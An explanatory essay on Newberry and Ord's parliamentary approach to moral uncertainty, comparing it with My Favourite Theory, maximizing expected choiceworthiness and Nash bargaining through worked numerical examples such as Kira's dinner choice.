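# Newberry and Ord's Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty

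## What problem does the moral parliament address, and where did the idea come from?

The moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is correct. The user imagines an assembly in which each theory she finds plausible has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, a colleague at Oxford. For years its best-known statement was a short blog post. Newberry and Ord (2021) then worked it out in a technical report for the university's Future of Humanity Institute, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

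### Uncertainty about morality itself

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral theory is correct. It can remain even when all the facts are known, whereas most advice about deciding under uncertainty concerns facts, such as whether it will rain. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether eating out is morally permissible.

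A person's *credence* in a moral theory is the probability they assign to its being true. An option's *choiceworthiness* according to a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. In the simple framework that MacAskill and colleagues use, an option is *permissible* on a theory when no available alternative is more choiceworthy. Philosophers in this field use the word *appropriate* for the option that is right once all of a person's moral credences are taken into account. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another when a rational and morally conscientious person, with the same options and beliefs, would prefer it. The task is to rank a person's options by appropriateness, given their credences.

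Some philosophers think there is no such ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls their view externalism. It holds that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about the facts, not on her doubts about morality. Elizabeth Harman, who defends it, argues that if such doubts mattered, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, which she thinks it does not.

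A case from MacAskill and colleagues supports the opposite view. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but she isn't sure. The risotto is at least as good on every moral view she takes seriously, and better on one. It is hard to deny that Jane would be making some kind of mistake if she ordered the foie gras, and only her uncertainty explains the mistake. But this is an easy case, and it doesn't show what to do when moral theories conflict.

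### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord's worked example is one where they do. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most, the linguine next and the curry least, but the pie comes at a heavy cost to pigs and the linguine at a heavy cost to clams. She divides her credence among four views:

- Human Welfare (40 percent) is a utilitarian view, so it requires whatever produces the most welfare, and it counts only the welfare of humans.
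- Vertebrate Welfare (30 percent) is a utilitarian view that also counts many animals, pigs among them, but treats the welfare of clams as negligible.
- Animal Welfare (10 percent) is a utilitarian view that counts all animals, clams included.
- No Pork (20 percent) is a deontological view, meaning one built on duties and prohibitions. It forbids eating pork, always.

| View | Credence | Dishes it permits | Dishes it rules out |
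|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Pie | Linguine, curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Linguine | Pie, curry |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Curry | Pie, linguine |
| No Pork | 20% | Linguine, curry | Pie |

A moral view can rule out two dishes for very different reasons. On Vertebrate Welfare, the curry is impermissible because Kira would have liked the linguine a little more, while the pork pie is impermissible because of the harm done to the pig.

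### Two methods that ignore the stakes

The simplest way to settle the matter is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. Under this rule, known as My Favourite Theory, Kira follows Human Welfare and orders the pork pie, although she is 60 percent confident that doing so is wrong. With this rule, she never has to weigh one theory against another.

Its best-known weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person who is 90 percent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10 percent to ethical egoism, the view that one should pursue one's own interest. If she splits her 90 percent evenly among ten forms of utilitarianism, each gets 9 percent, and egoism becomes her favourite theory. She must then do what egoism recommends, even when all ten forms of utilitarianism condemn it.

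Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) defended the rule in *In defence of my favourite theory*. They count two theories as versions of one theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides theories too finely. They describe someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. She is unsure how much extra weight to give, so her 98 percent is split among 98 versions at 1 percent each. Utilitarianism then has the highest credence, so under the rule she would follow it even in a choice where every version of prioritarianism opposes it.

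Gustafsson was not much moved by this, but he later gave up My Favourite Theory for a different reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) presents the following case. Suppose you have credence one half in each of two theories, and you know that a new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 60 percent, but you don't know which. You will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on whichever theory the argument has favoured and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the bold option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favour it, so your policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for playing safe. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true. The policy is therefore worse in advance than playing safe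 according to both theories, and you can see this without comparing their units. This objection is more damaging because no principle for counting theories answers it.

A natural amendment, called My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. For each dish, Kira adds up her credences in the views that permit it. She gets 40 percent for the pie, 50 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, so she orders the linguine. The egoism problem disappears, because the credences in ten utilitarian variants that agree on a choice add up to 90 percent whether the variants are counted as one theory or ten.

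But the sum reflects only whether an option is permissible, not how bad an impermissible option is. For Human Welfare, the choice is about how much Kira enjoys one meal. For the two animal-welfare views, it involves slaughtering creatures that matter morally, and for No Pork, it might breach an absolute prohibition. Newberry and Ord's intuition is that views with so much at stake should have more influence over this dinner. My Favourite Theory also ignores how much is at stake for each view.

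MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the point with a doctor, Susan, who has a drug and two patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She is evenly divided on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug would be slightly wrong on either view. Each of her other two options is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting looks like the sensible hedge, but both simple rules exclude it because neither view permits it.

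Gustafsson replies to the complaint about stakes that more can be at stake on one theory than on another only if the two share a common scale, and it is far from clear that they do. The intuition about Kira's dinner therefore assumes a common scale, and that same assumption causes the most trouble for the next method.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, carries over the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives each option a number for its choiceworthiness. One multiplies each number by one's credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total:

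expected choiceworthiness of an option = the sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × the option's choiceworthiness on that theory)

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC at book length, for cases where the theories share a scale. Their main argument is that people should handle uncertainty the same way whatever it is about. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7, even though the digit is fixed by necessity, as moral truths presumably are.

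For Kira's dinner, Newberry and Ord say only that MEC would plausibly favour the curry, the one dish that avoids both the pork and the slaughter. They give no numbers, so the figures below are illustrative.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 10 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −56 |
| Linguine with clams | 8 | 8 | −50 | 0 | 0.6 |
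| Lentil curry | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The sum is 0.6 for the linguine (3.2 + 2.4 − 5 + 0) and 4.8 for the curry (2.4 + 1.8 + 0.6 + 0). Kira orders the curry, even though it was the dish least likely to be permissible. Her 10 percent credence in Animal Welfare is enough to keep her from ordering the clams, because the harm to them is so great under that theory.

Dividing all three of Animal Welfare's numbers by ten changes neither the theory's ranking of the dishes nor the relative size of the gaps between them. But the linguine now scores 5.1 and the curry 4.26, so Kira orders the linguine. (She switches once the numbers fall below a quarter of their original size.) If a moral theory settles only the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps, both sets of numbers represent it equally well, and MEC's verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. This is the problem of intertheoretic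 comparison, the problem of how to measure choiceworthiness under different theories on one scale.

MacAskill and colleagues have a decent answer for this case, which is that two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count share an obvious scale, since both agree about humans. Kira's enjoyment of her curry should therefore be worth 6 on all three of her utilitarian views, and dividing one view's values by ten breaks that agreement.

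No such anchor exists between Human Welfare and No Pork. Suppose Kira had 80 percent credence in Human Welfare and 20 percent in No Pork. Ordering the pie over the linguine would gain her 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in expected enjoyment. The pie would be the better choice only if eating pork is less than 8 units wrong on No Pork, which is four times the difference in pleasure between the two dinners. Neither theory provides a way to tell whether eating pork is worse than that.

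Philosophers have proposed ways to construct a common scale, such as adjusting each theory's numbers to have the same variance across all possible options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this requires a way to weight the infinitely many possible options, and it isn't obvious that any weighting is principled.

The other standard objection is fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence can decide the choice because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. In the table, the curry leads the linguine by 4.2. A fifth theory with a credence of one in a thousand could reverse this lead if it rated the linguine about 4,200 units above the curry. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

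Infinite stakes make the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is 99 percent sure that he should, but gives 1 percent credence to an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If "never" means that lying is infinitely bad, then one percent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, and under MEC Doug must let ten people die. But Doug should also give a little credence to a view on which failing to save them is infinitely bad. MEC then stops working altogether, because the two infinities leave no defined total to maximize.

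MacAskill and colleagues respond mainly that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, as when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. They expect the same solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty. This is a fair defence of treating the two alike, but it doesn't solve Doug's problem.

### From a blog post to a report

Catholic theologians debated a form of the underlying question in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when they argued over whether one may do something that is only probably permissible. Philosophers then largely dropped the subject until the end of the twentieth century. Bostrom (2009) sketched the parliament in *Moral uncertainty*, posted on the blog *Overcoming Bias* on January 1 of that year. By then, the difficulty of finding a common scale for different moral theories was already central to the problem.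 Bostrom gave the example of an action that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. If you are unsure whether the total or the average matters, it is unclear how you should combine the two figures.

Bostrom described the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" that he and Ord did not think literally correct. He gave the example of a person with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly pursue her own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates could concede most issues in exchange for the few they cared about most. She might give part of her income to research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and otherwise live selfishly.

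From the start, in *Moral uncertainty*, the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a bloc with 51 percent does not have all the power. The option with the most votes actually always wins, though the delegates don't know this. The person therefore avoids the drawback of leaving her conduct to chance.

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, called the model under-specified and invited readers to formalize it together.

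The 2021 report kept Bostrom's device of the deceived delegates, named the voting rule proportional chances voting, and explained why one might want it. Newberry and Ord also compared the parliament with its rivals on a common case, argued that at least some versions of it differ from every version of MEC, and raised objections of their own. They showed how to redescribe the rival methods as parliaments with different rules. My Favourite Theory, for instance, becomes a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. They acknowledged that they had not supplied a complete formal model. They presented the moral parliament as a family of possible methods and tentatively favoured one version.

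## How do the delegates bargain and vote?

In the version Newberry and Ord favour, the user assigns seats, the delegates negotiate, and each delegate casts one ballot. The user supplies the options and her credences, as she would for any other decision rule. In the simplest case, each percentage point of credence gives a theory one seat, so Kira's parliament has 100 delegates, 40 of them for Human Welfare. A credence of a tenth of a percent requires 1,000 delegates, since it's unclear what a tenth of a delegate would be.

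During the negotiation, delegates can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. They can't do everything that politicians do. In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom said he wanted to rule out blackmail and similar tactics, but admitted that he and Ord had not fully specified this.

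The delegates then vote under a deception proposed by Bostrom. They believe the decision will be made by proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The person using the approach actually applies plurality voting and does whatever got the most votes.

### Why the delegates believe in a lottery

The imagined lottery is meant to stop a bare majority from holding all the power, a problem that real legislatures share. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) point out in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that a faction with 49 percent of the seats may be unable to influence any decision. They argue that only a voting rule that uses chance can fix this, because without chance, a coalition strong enough to secure its own compromise can also make everyone else's votes worthless.

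In a lottery, every vote affects the odds. Holden Karnofsky, in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, gives the example of a bill with 70 votes for it and 30 against, which passes with a probability of 70 percent. The 70 supporters would still want to make a deal with some of the 30, because each vote they win over raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point.

Karnofsky could find no one else discussing this mechanism, but the random draw it uses is older. In a thought experiment about electing legislators, Amar (1984) proposed drawing one ballot at random and electing the candidate named on it, so that a candidate with 60 percent of the vote has a 60 percent chance of winning. Voting theorists study a similar rule called random dictator, which picks a voter at random and adopts her first choice.

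Newberry and Ord accept that their rule is mathematically similar to random dictator. They give it a separate name because the delegates bargain before the draw, so the winning ballot may contain a compromise, and "dictator" is a poor word for whoever cast it. That's reasonable, but voters under random dictator could also bargain before the draw if they can trust each other to keep a bargain.

### A worked bargain

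Suppose theory T1 has 60 delegates and theory T2 has 40. Option A is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, and option B is worth 0 on T1 and 1 on T2. Option C is a compromise worth 0.55 on each, meaning that either side would be indifferent between C and a gamble with a 55 percent chance of its favourite option and a 45 percent chance of its worst. These values don't compare the two theories' scales.

| What the delegates do | Votes for A, B, C | Lottery's worth on T1 | Lottery's worth on T2 | Plurality winner |
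|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no deal | 60, 40, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| All vote for C | 0, 0, 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | C |
| Send 40 from each side to C | 20, 0, 80 | 0.64 | 0.44 | C |

T1's delegates refuse a wholesale switch to C, which would lower their expected value from 0.60 to 0.55. But they will agree to move one vote to C for each vote that T2's delegates move there. Each trade removes one ballot for A and one for B from the lottery, together worth 0.01 on each theory, and adds two ballots for C, worth 0.011. The delegates can do this 40 times before T2 runs out of votes, which leaves both sides 0.04 better off.

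Other splits would also work. If all of T2's delegates vote for C, both sides do better than in the no-deal lottery as long as between 33 and 48 of T1's delegates join them. The exact number would matter in a real lottery. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats moral uncertainty as a formal bargaining problem of this sort.

Under plurality the exact number makes no difference, because C wins in every case. The user does C for certain, which is worth 0.55 on T1. That's less than the 0.64 T1's delegates expected from the deal, and less than the 0.60 they expected without one. If they had known the real rule was plurality, they could have all voted for A and got 1. T2's delegates get 0.55, which is more than the 0.44 they expected from the deal.

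T1's side loses from the bargain, so one can't defend C by saying that both sides gain. C may well still be a sensible choice for someone with these credences, and nobody has been wronged, because the delegates are imaginary.

When no compromise is available, the minority loses. Without C, A wins with 60 votes, although T2's delegates thought they had a 40 percent chance of winning. A reader in the LessWrong thread described a harsher case with one decision and two options. On one theory, A is vastly worse than B, while on the other, which is very slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. Another reader suggested adding dummy motions that the user would never carry out, to give the delegates something to bargain with, but admitted that this was "quite ugly".

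Delegates can gain by breaking their promises. Once those in the worked example have agreed to the swap, any T1 delegate can add 0.0045 to the lottery's value according to T1 by voting for A after all, and T2's delegates are similarly tempted to vote for B. If they all do so, the deal fails. Newberry and Ord don't explain what makes a promise binding.

Heitzig and Simmons have a voting rule that would remove the incentive to cheat. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 21 means "I approve of this if fewer than 21 percent of voters don't". A ballot is drawn at random, and of the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approval overall wins. Suppose 40 delegates from each side give C a 21. Only 20 of the 100 delegates hold out, which is below 21 percent, so C gets its 80 percent chance. If one more delegate backs out, there are 21 holdouts and all the approvals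 lapse, which returns both sides to the no-deal lottery.

They tested this rule on more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions. On a scale from 0 for a voter's least-preferred option to 100 for her favourite, average satisfaction was about 61 under this rule, compared with 67 under plurality and 57 when a randomly drawn ballot decided. Plurality's lead was modest, and making compromise easier can recover much of the satisfaction lost by drawing a ballot at random. But the simulations settled decisions by actual lottery, with no switch to plurality at the end.

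### The doomsday button

The user could hold a real lottery instead of deceiving the delegates, but Newberry and Ord object that she might end up doing something almost no delegate supported. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) argue more strongly against lotteries in an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a paper on training software agents.

Newberry and Ord object that random dictator never picks a compromise. Suppose one theory rates three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another rates them at 100, 99 and 0. The middle action is nearly perfect on both theories, but it is neither theory's first choice, so random dictator never selects it. Delegates who bargain can easily agree on it, because if the theories have equal numbers of delegates, each side expects 50 from random dictator and 99 from the compromise.

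Their other objection applies to any lottery that gives every theory a say in proportion to its credence. Suppose an agent could press a button that would shut down the internet forever. Pressing it is abhorrent according to theories with 99.9 percent of the credence, but highly desirable according to an anti-technology theory with the remaining 0.1 percent. One draw carries a one-in-a-thousand risk that the agent presses the button. If the agent draws again for every action, it will more likely than not have pressed the button after 693 draws, and it is virtually certain to press it eventually.

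Heitzig and Simmons recommend lotteries for everyday decisions partly because the luck evens out over many draws. This is true of choices about dinner, but when a bad outcome would be irreversible, repeated draws make it more likely to happen at some point.

One could make a single random draw to select a policy for all future decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, because many teams might deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and every later change in credences would seem to require a new draw.

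The plurality step answers this objection. If only one delegate in a thousand votes for the button, it won't win, however often the parliament meets, unless the other delegates scatter their votes almost completely.

Less extreme scattering is a real problem, however. The person described earlier has 9 percent credence in each of ten forms of utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism. Suppose each form of utilitarianism favours a slightly different charity, regards the other nine charities as almost as good, and condemns keeping the money. The utilitarian delegates think they have a 90 percent chance of sending the money to charity however they divide their votes, so they have little reason to unite behind one charity. Each charity then gets 9 votes, and keeping the money wins with 10.

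This is the same verdict that counted against My Favourite Theory. Newberry and Ord say that with their parliament, we needn't worry about how to count theories, but their example assumes that all ten forms of utilitarianism recommend the same option. In the LessWrong thread, readers discussing vote-splitting suggested approval voting, or elimination rounds in which the delegates believe each round is the only vote. Either might help, but would change the procedure in the 2021 report.

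### Bargaining with a tiny minority

The plurality step keeps the user from pressing the button, but the delegates still bargain as though she might. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, the theory with 60 percent of the credence rates its favourite action at 100 and the button at −10,000. Its delegates think the lone technophobe in a chamber of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the button pressed, which lowers their expected score by about 10 points. They should be willing to give up almost that much for her vote. Any concession they make is a real loss, even though the lottery they fear will never be held.

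Newberry and Ord see the incentive to bargain with even small minorities as an advantage of the rule. Some readers on LessWrong were less comfortable with it. One noted that if a delegate threatened to vote against something important, the others would try desperately to bargain for her vote, unless the voting rule protected them from a lone holdout. A majority threshold would protect them, but the imagined lottery is meant to remove that threshold.

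A ban on blackmail would help against a delegate who threatens to vote for something that her own theory condemns. It wouldn't stop the technophobe. She sincerely wants the button pressed, so she is making an ordinary trade when she offers to vote for something else in return for concessions.

The most the others will concede to her is her chance of winning multiplied by how bad the button is on their own theories. She can't raise that limit by claiming that the button would be infinitely good, though such a claim would give a fanatical theory more influence under MEC. She might also settle for very little, since she gives up only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The gap between the least she would accept and the most they would concede can be enormous, and Newberry and Ord don't say where in the gap the deal should fall. A suggestion from the LessWrong thread is to replace the clever negotiators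 with a fixed algorithm that determines which deals each delegate accepts.

### Does Kira's parliament choose the curry?

Newberry and Ord think it most plausible that Kira's parliament would recommend the lentil curry, as MEC does. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, and those who fear the pie or the linguine have an incentive to negotiate votes away from those dishes. They call this an assessment, not a formal result.

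An agreement on the curry is less secure than it looks, because the curry is the worst dish on Human Welfare and the 40 delegates for that view have nothing to gain from agreeing to it. On the same illustrative values as before, Human Welfare rates the pie at 10, the linguine at 8 and the curry at 6. No Pork is indifferent between the linguine and the curry, so suppose its 20 delegates start out voting for the curry. That makes 40 votes for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry. This lottery is worth 8.2 on Human Welfare, while the curry for certain is worth 6. No deal confined to this dinner can compensate the Human Welfare delegates for accepting the curry, because every lottery over the three dishes is worth at least 6 to them.

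The other 60 delegates could outvote Human Welfare's if at least 11 of Vertebrate Welfare's delegates switched from the linguine to the curry. But Vertebrate Welfare's delegates slightly prefer the linguine, and they believe a lottery will decide the meal, so that switching would leave the pie's chance at 40 percent. Animal Welfare's ten delegates would love them to switch but have nothing to offer in return that evening.

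A deal on the linguine is much easier to strike. No Pork's 20 delegates could offer to move from the curry to the linguine if 15 of Human Welfare's delegates move there from the pie. The lottery's value under Human Welfare would rise from 8.2 to 8.3, and the chance of pork would fall from 40 percent to 25. The linguine would then have 65 votes, and Kira would order it. If No Pork's delegates voted for the linguine from the start, it would have 50 votes and win without any deal. It is hard to say whether No Pork's offer amounts to blackmail, given that its delegates lose nothing by voting for either dish.

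The delegates could still agree on the curry if they traded votes across several decisions. Suppose the parliament is also settling Kira's holiday, and Human Welfare's delegates value their preferred trip 10 points more than the one the others plan to vote for. Each vote the others switch to that trip gains Human Welfare's delegates a tenth of a point, so 23 votes would more than make up for the 2.2 points they lose on the curry. The others might well agree, because they would gain a great deal by keeping the pie out of the lottery. But three votes would be enough to get Human Welfare's delegates to accept the linguine, so Animal Welfare's delegates would have to provide the rest of the compensation for the curry themselves, probably over many decisions.

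The verdict therefore depends on how much the parliament decides at once. Newberry and Ord note that broader decisions leave more room for compromise but are harder to think through. They advise convening the parliament for ordinary, well-defined choices. The case for the curry is weak if the parliament is deciding only a single dinner.

### Rival methods as voting rules

Newberry and Ord also translate rivals other than My Favourite Theory into parliaments. My Favourite Option becomes approval voting, in which each delegate approves every option her theory permits and the option with the most approvals wins. MEC becomes range voting, in which each delegate gives every option a score and the option with the highest total wins. Both parliaments forbid deals and tactical voting.

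The translation of MEC works because each dish's total score is its expected value multiplied by the number of delegates. If Kira's 100 delegates score the dishes using their own theories' illustrative values, the curry gets 480 points, the linguine 60 and the pie −5,600. The ban on tactical voting is essential because delegates who could give any score would give enormous ones.

In the parliament, the problem of intertheoretic comparison becomes the question of how delegates should score the options on their ballots. They might report scores on a common scale, if there is one. Or the rules might require each delegate to give her worst dish 0 and her best dish 1. With the same illustrative values, the second ballot gives the linguine about 75 points, the curry 59 and the pie 40, which changes Kira's dinner even though her moral views are the same.

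Newberry and Ord recognise that describing every method as a kind of parliament could make the term uninformative. Their own proposal differs by letting delegates bargain, which the parliamentary versions of My Favourite Option and MEC prohibit.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a Moral Parliament Tool, which lets donors fill a parliament with worldviews and choose how it divides a budget. To demonstrate the tool, its researchers modelled the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They used a 2019 survey to assign the seats, and gave two-thirds to utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament considered nine hypothetical projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

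| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting (delegates rank the projects and one takes everything) | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace (each worldview spends its own share) | The widest spread of projects |
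| Nash bargaining (the worldviews can also trade) | Much the same as the marketplace |

None of these runs used proportional chances voting. The allocations also shouldn't be given much weight, since the researchers found it hard to agree on many of the default values and chose ones that produced intuitive rankings. But they applied every rule to the same worldviews and projects, so the differences between the allocations come from the rules. The rules can also differ in how their results change when an estimate changes. In another test, with all worldviews equally represented, the researchers increased tenfold the estimated scale of a project to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The project was then favoured under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting.

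## Does the parliament choose better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness?

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament largely avoids the two main problems with maximizing expected choiceworthiness because a theory's power depends only on one's credence in it. The delegates don't need a common scale, since each compares outcomes by the standards of her own theory. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a million doesn't give it more seats or change which deals its delegates would accept.

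Stakes still matter within a theory, because delegates can trade votes on minor issues for votes on grave ones. If every issue is grave according to a theory, its delegates gain nothing, because they have no more votes to trade than before. This is an advantage for anyone who doubts that a common scale exists for comparing stakes across theories, but it doesn't show that the parliament makes better choices. Newberry and Ord use a diagram to argue that it does.

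### Compromises and extremes

The diagram plots each option's choiceworthiness on a theory T1 vertically and on a theory T2 horizontally. Option A, at the top left, is excellent on T1 but barely conscionable on T2, and option B, at the bottom right, is the reverse. The shaded region between them contains possible compromises that are at least somewhat choiceworthy on both theories. Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that any option in this region would be more appropriate than A or B.

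MEC does not easily choose a compromise between A and B. On a graph with each theory's choiceworthiness on its own axis, options with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on the exchange rate between the theories' scales. MEC chooses the first option that such a line touches as it slides in from the top right. It therefore never chooses a compromise that lies below the line joining A and B, and it chooses one slightly above that line only for a narrow range of slopes.

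In the bargain from the previous section, T1 has 60 percent of the credence. Option A is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on the other theory, B is worth the reverse, and the compromise C is worth 0.55 on both. If the theories share a scale, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 and C has 0.55, so MEC picks A. MEC would pick C only if the credence in T1 were between 45 and 55 percent.

The parliament chooses C much more often than MEC does. If the delegates trade votes one for one until the smaller side runs out, C wins whenever the credence in T1 is between 25 and 75 percent. At 70 percent, for example, 30 delegates from each side move to C, which beats A by 60 votes to 40. With any fixed exchange rate, MEC chooses C over a narrower range of credences, so Newberry and Ord are right that a parliament can differ from every version of MEC.

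Under the voting rule Newberry and Ord favour, a parliament can't recommend a compromise *below* the line if its delegates value a lottery by its expected choiceworthiness, although Newberry and Ord suggest that it could. Let D be a compromise worth 0.45 on both theories. If the credence in T1 is *p*, the no-deal lottery is worth *p* on T1 and 1 − *p* on T2, for a total of 1. D's total is only 0.9. Any deal that gives D a chance of winning therefore brings the total below 1, so at least one side does worse than it would with no deal. Trading across several decisions doesn't help, because delegates who want to compromise can split their votes evenly between A and B, which is worth 0.5 on each theory rather than D's 0.45.

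The parliament would choose D only with different delegates or different rules. Risk-averse delegates might accept it. If they value a lottery by the expected square root of choiceworthiness, D is worth 0.67 to each side, more than the 0.6 and 0.4 they expect without a deal. But if the theories themselves rank gambles this way, one could plot the square roots on the graph instead, and D would lie above the line, where MEC can choose it too. A parliament could also settle on D if lotteries were impossible and failure to agree meant the worst outcome for both sides, but those rules are very different from proportional chances voting.

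The difficulty shows up under a voting rule described by Heitzig and Simmons, in which a proposed consensus wins only if every voter prefers it to a lottery over the voters' favourites. C wins when the credences are equal but not when they are 60/40, and D never wins. Anyone who feels that D is more appropriate than A or B has to explain why she would choose D over a fair coin toss between A and B, when the coin toss is better on both theories.

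### What people count as a compromise

Newberry and Ord say the parliament seems to fit our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested the related question of whether people's idea of a good compromise fits a sum of values, as in MEC, or a product, as in the standard formula in bargaining theory.

Participants in the United States read about three proposals from a health department, each affecting three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for every group, while another would cut it by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third. The unequal cuts have a larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal cuts have a product about thirteen times as large.

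The researchers collected 216 answers in each of four conditions to scenarios where the two formulas disagreed. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 answers (54 percent) matched the product and 37 (17 percent) matched the sum. When they also saw charts, between 67 and 76 percent matched the product. This held even when the chart drew each proposal's sum as an area, which should have made participants more likely to choose by the sum. The results with charts are probably the better guide. In control scenarios, where both formulas favoured the same proposal, only 42 percent of answers from participants without charts picked that proposal, and guessing would have produced 33 percent.

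This is good evidence about compromises between groups of people, but weaker evidence about moral theories. A group that saves $1 while its neighbours save $101 has a complaint about fairness, but a moral theory can't be treated unfairly. The question also asked for the best compromise, and a defender of MEC can agree that A is not a compromise and still think it is the right choice.

### Bargaining without a vote

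Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and model only the bargain. They treat each theory as a party to a negotiation and use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, it selects the option *a* that maximizes

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

where u₁(a) is the option's choiceworthiness on the first theory, p₁ is the credence in that theory, and d₁ is the theory's value for the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. The options include lotteries. Changing a theory's units multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the method needs no common scale. It also gives the same answer whether one counts two identical theories separately or together.

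The formula specifies the terms of the deal, which Newberry and Ord leave open. But it needs a disagreement point, and there is no fact about what would happen if an imaginary negotiation broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, the random dictator lottery, and doing nothing. The choice of disagreement point affects the answer, as the 60/40 example shows.

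| Method | Choice | Worth on T1 | Worth on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC with a shared scale | A | 1 | 0 |
| Nash, disagreement point is the worst results | 11% chance of A, 89% of C | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Nash, disagreement point is random dictator | 21% chance of A, 79% of C | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Parliament, decided by plurality | C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When the disagreement point is random dictator, the Nash solution is almost the same as the deal in which 40 delegates from each side moved to C. The Nash formula is therefore a decent model of what the delegates *think* they are agreeing to, before the user switches to plurality.

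Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give an example with a better compromise, worth 0.7 on each theory. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result, the Nash solution is this compromise for any credence in T1 between 30 and 70 percent. MEC chooses the compromise over the same range if both theories' values run from 0 to 1 on a shared scale, so bargaining has no advantage there. The methods differ only outside that range, where MEC chooses an extreme option and the Nash solution mixes that option with the compromise.

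The Nash method does not rule out fanaticism either. Suppose T1 has 99 percent of the credence and T2 has 1 percent, and they disagree about two options, each rating its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. If a breakdown in bargaining would be worth −1,000 on T1 and −1 on T2, the Nash solution is T2's favourite, because T1's side has so much more to lose. With random dictator as the disagreement point, T2's favourite gets only a 1 percent chance. A theory's power depends on its credence alone only if one chooses the disagreement point carefully.

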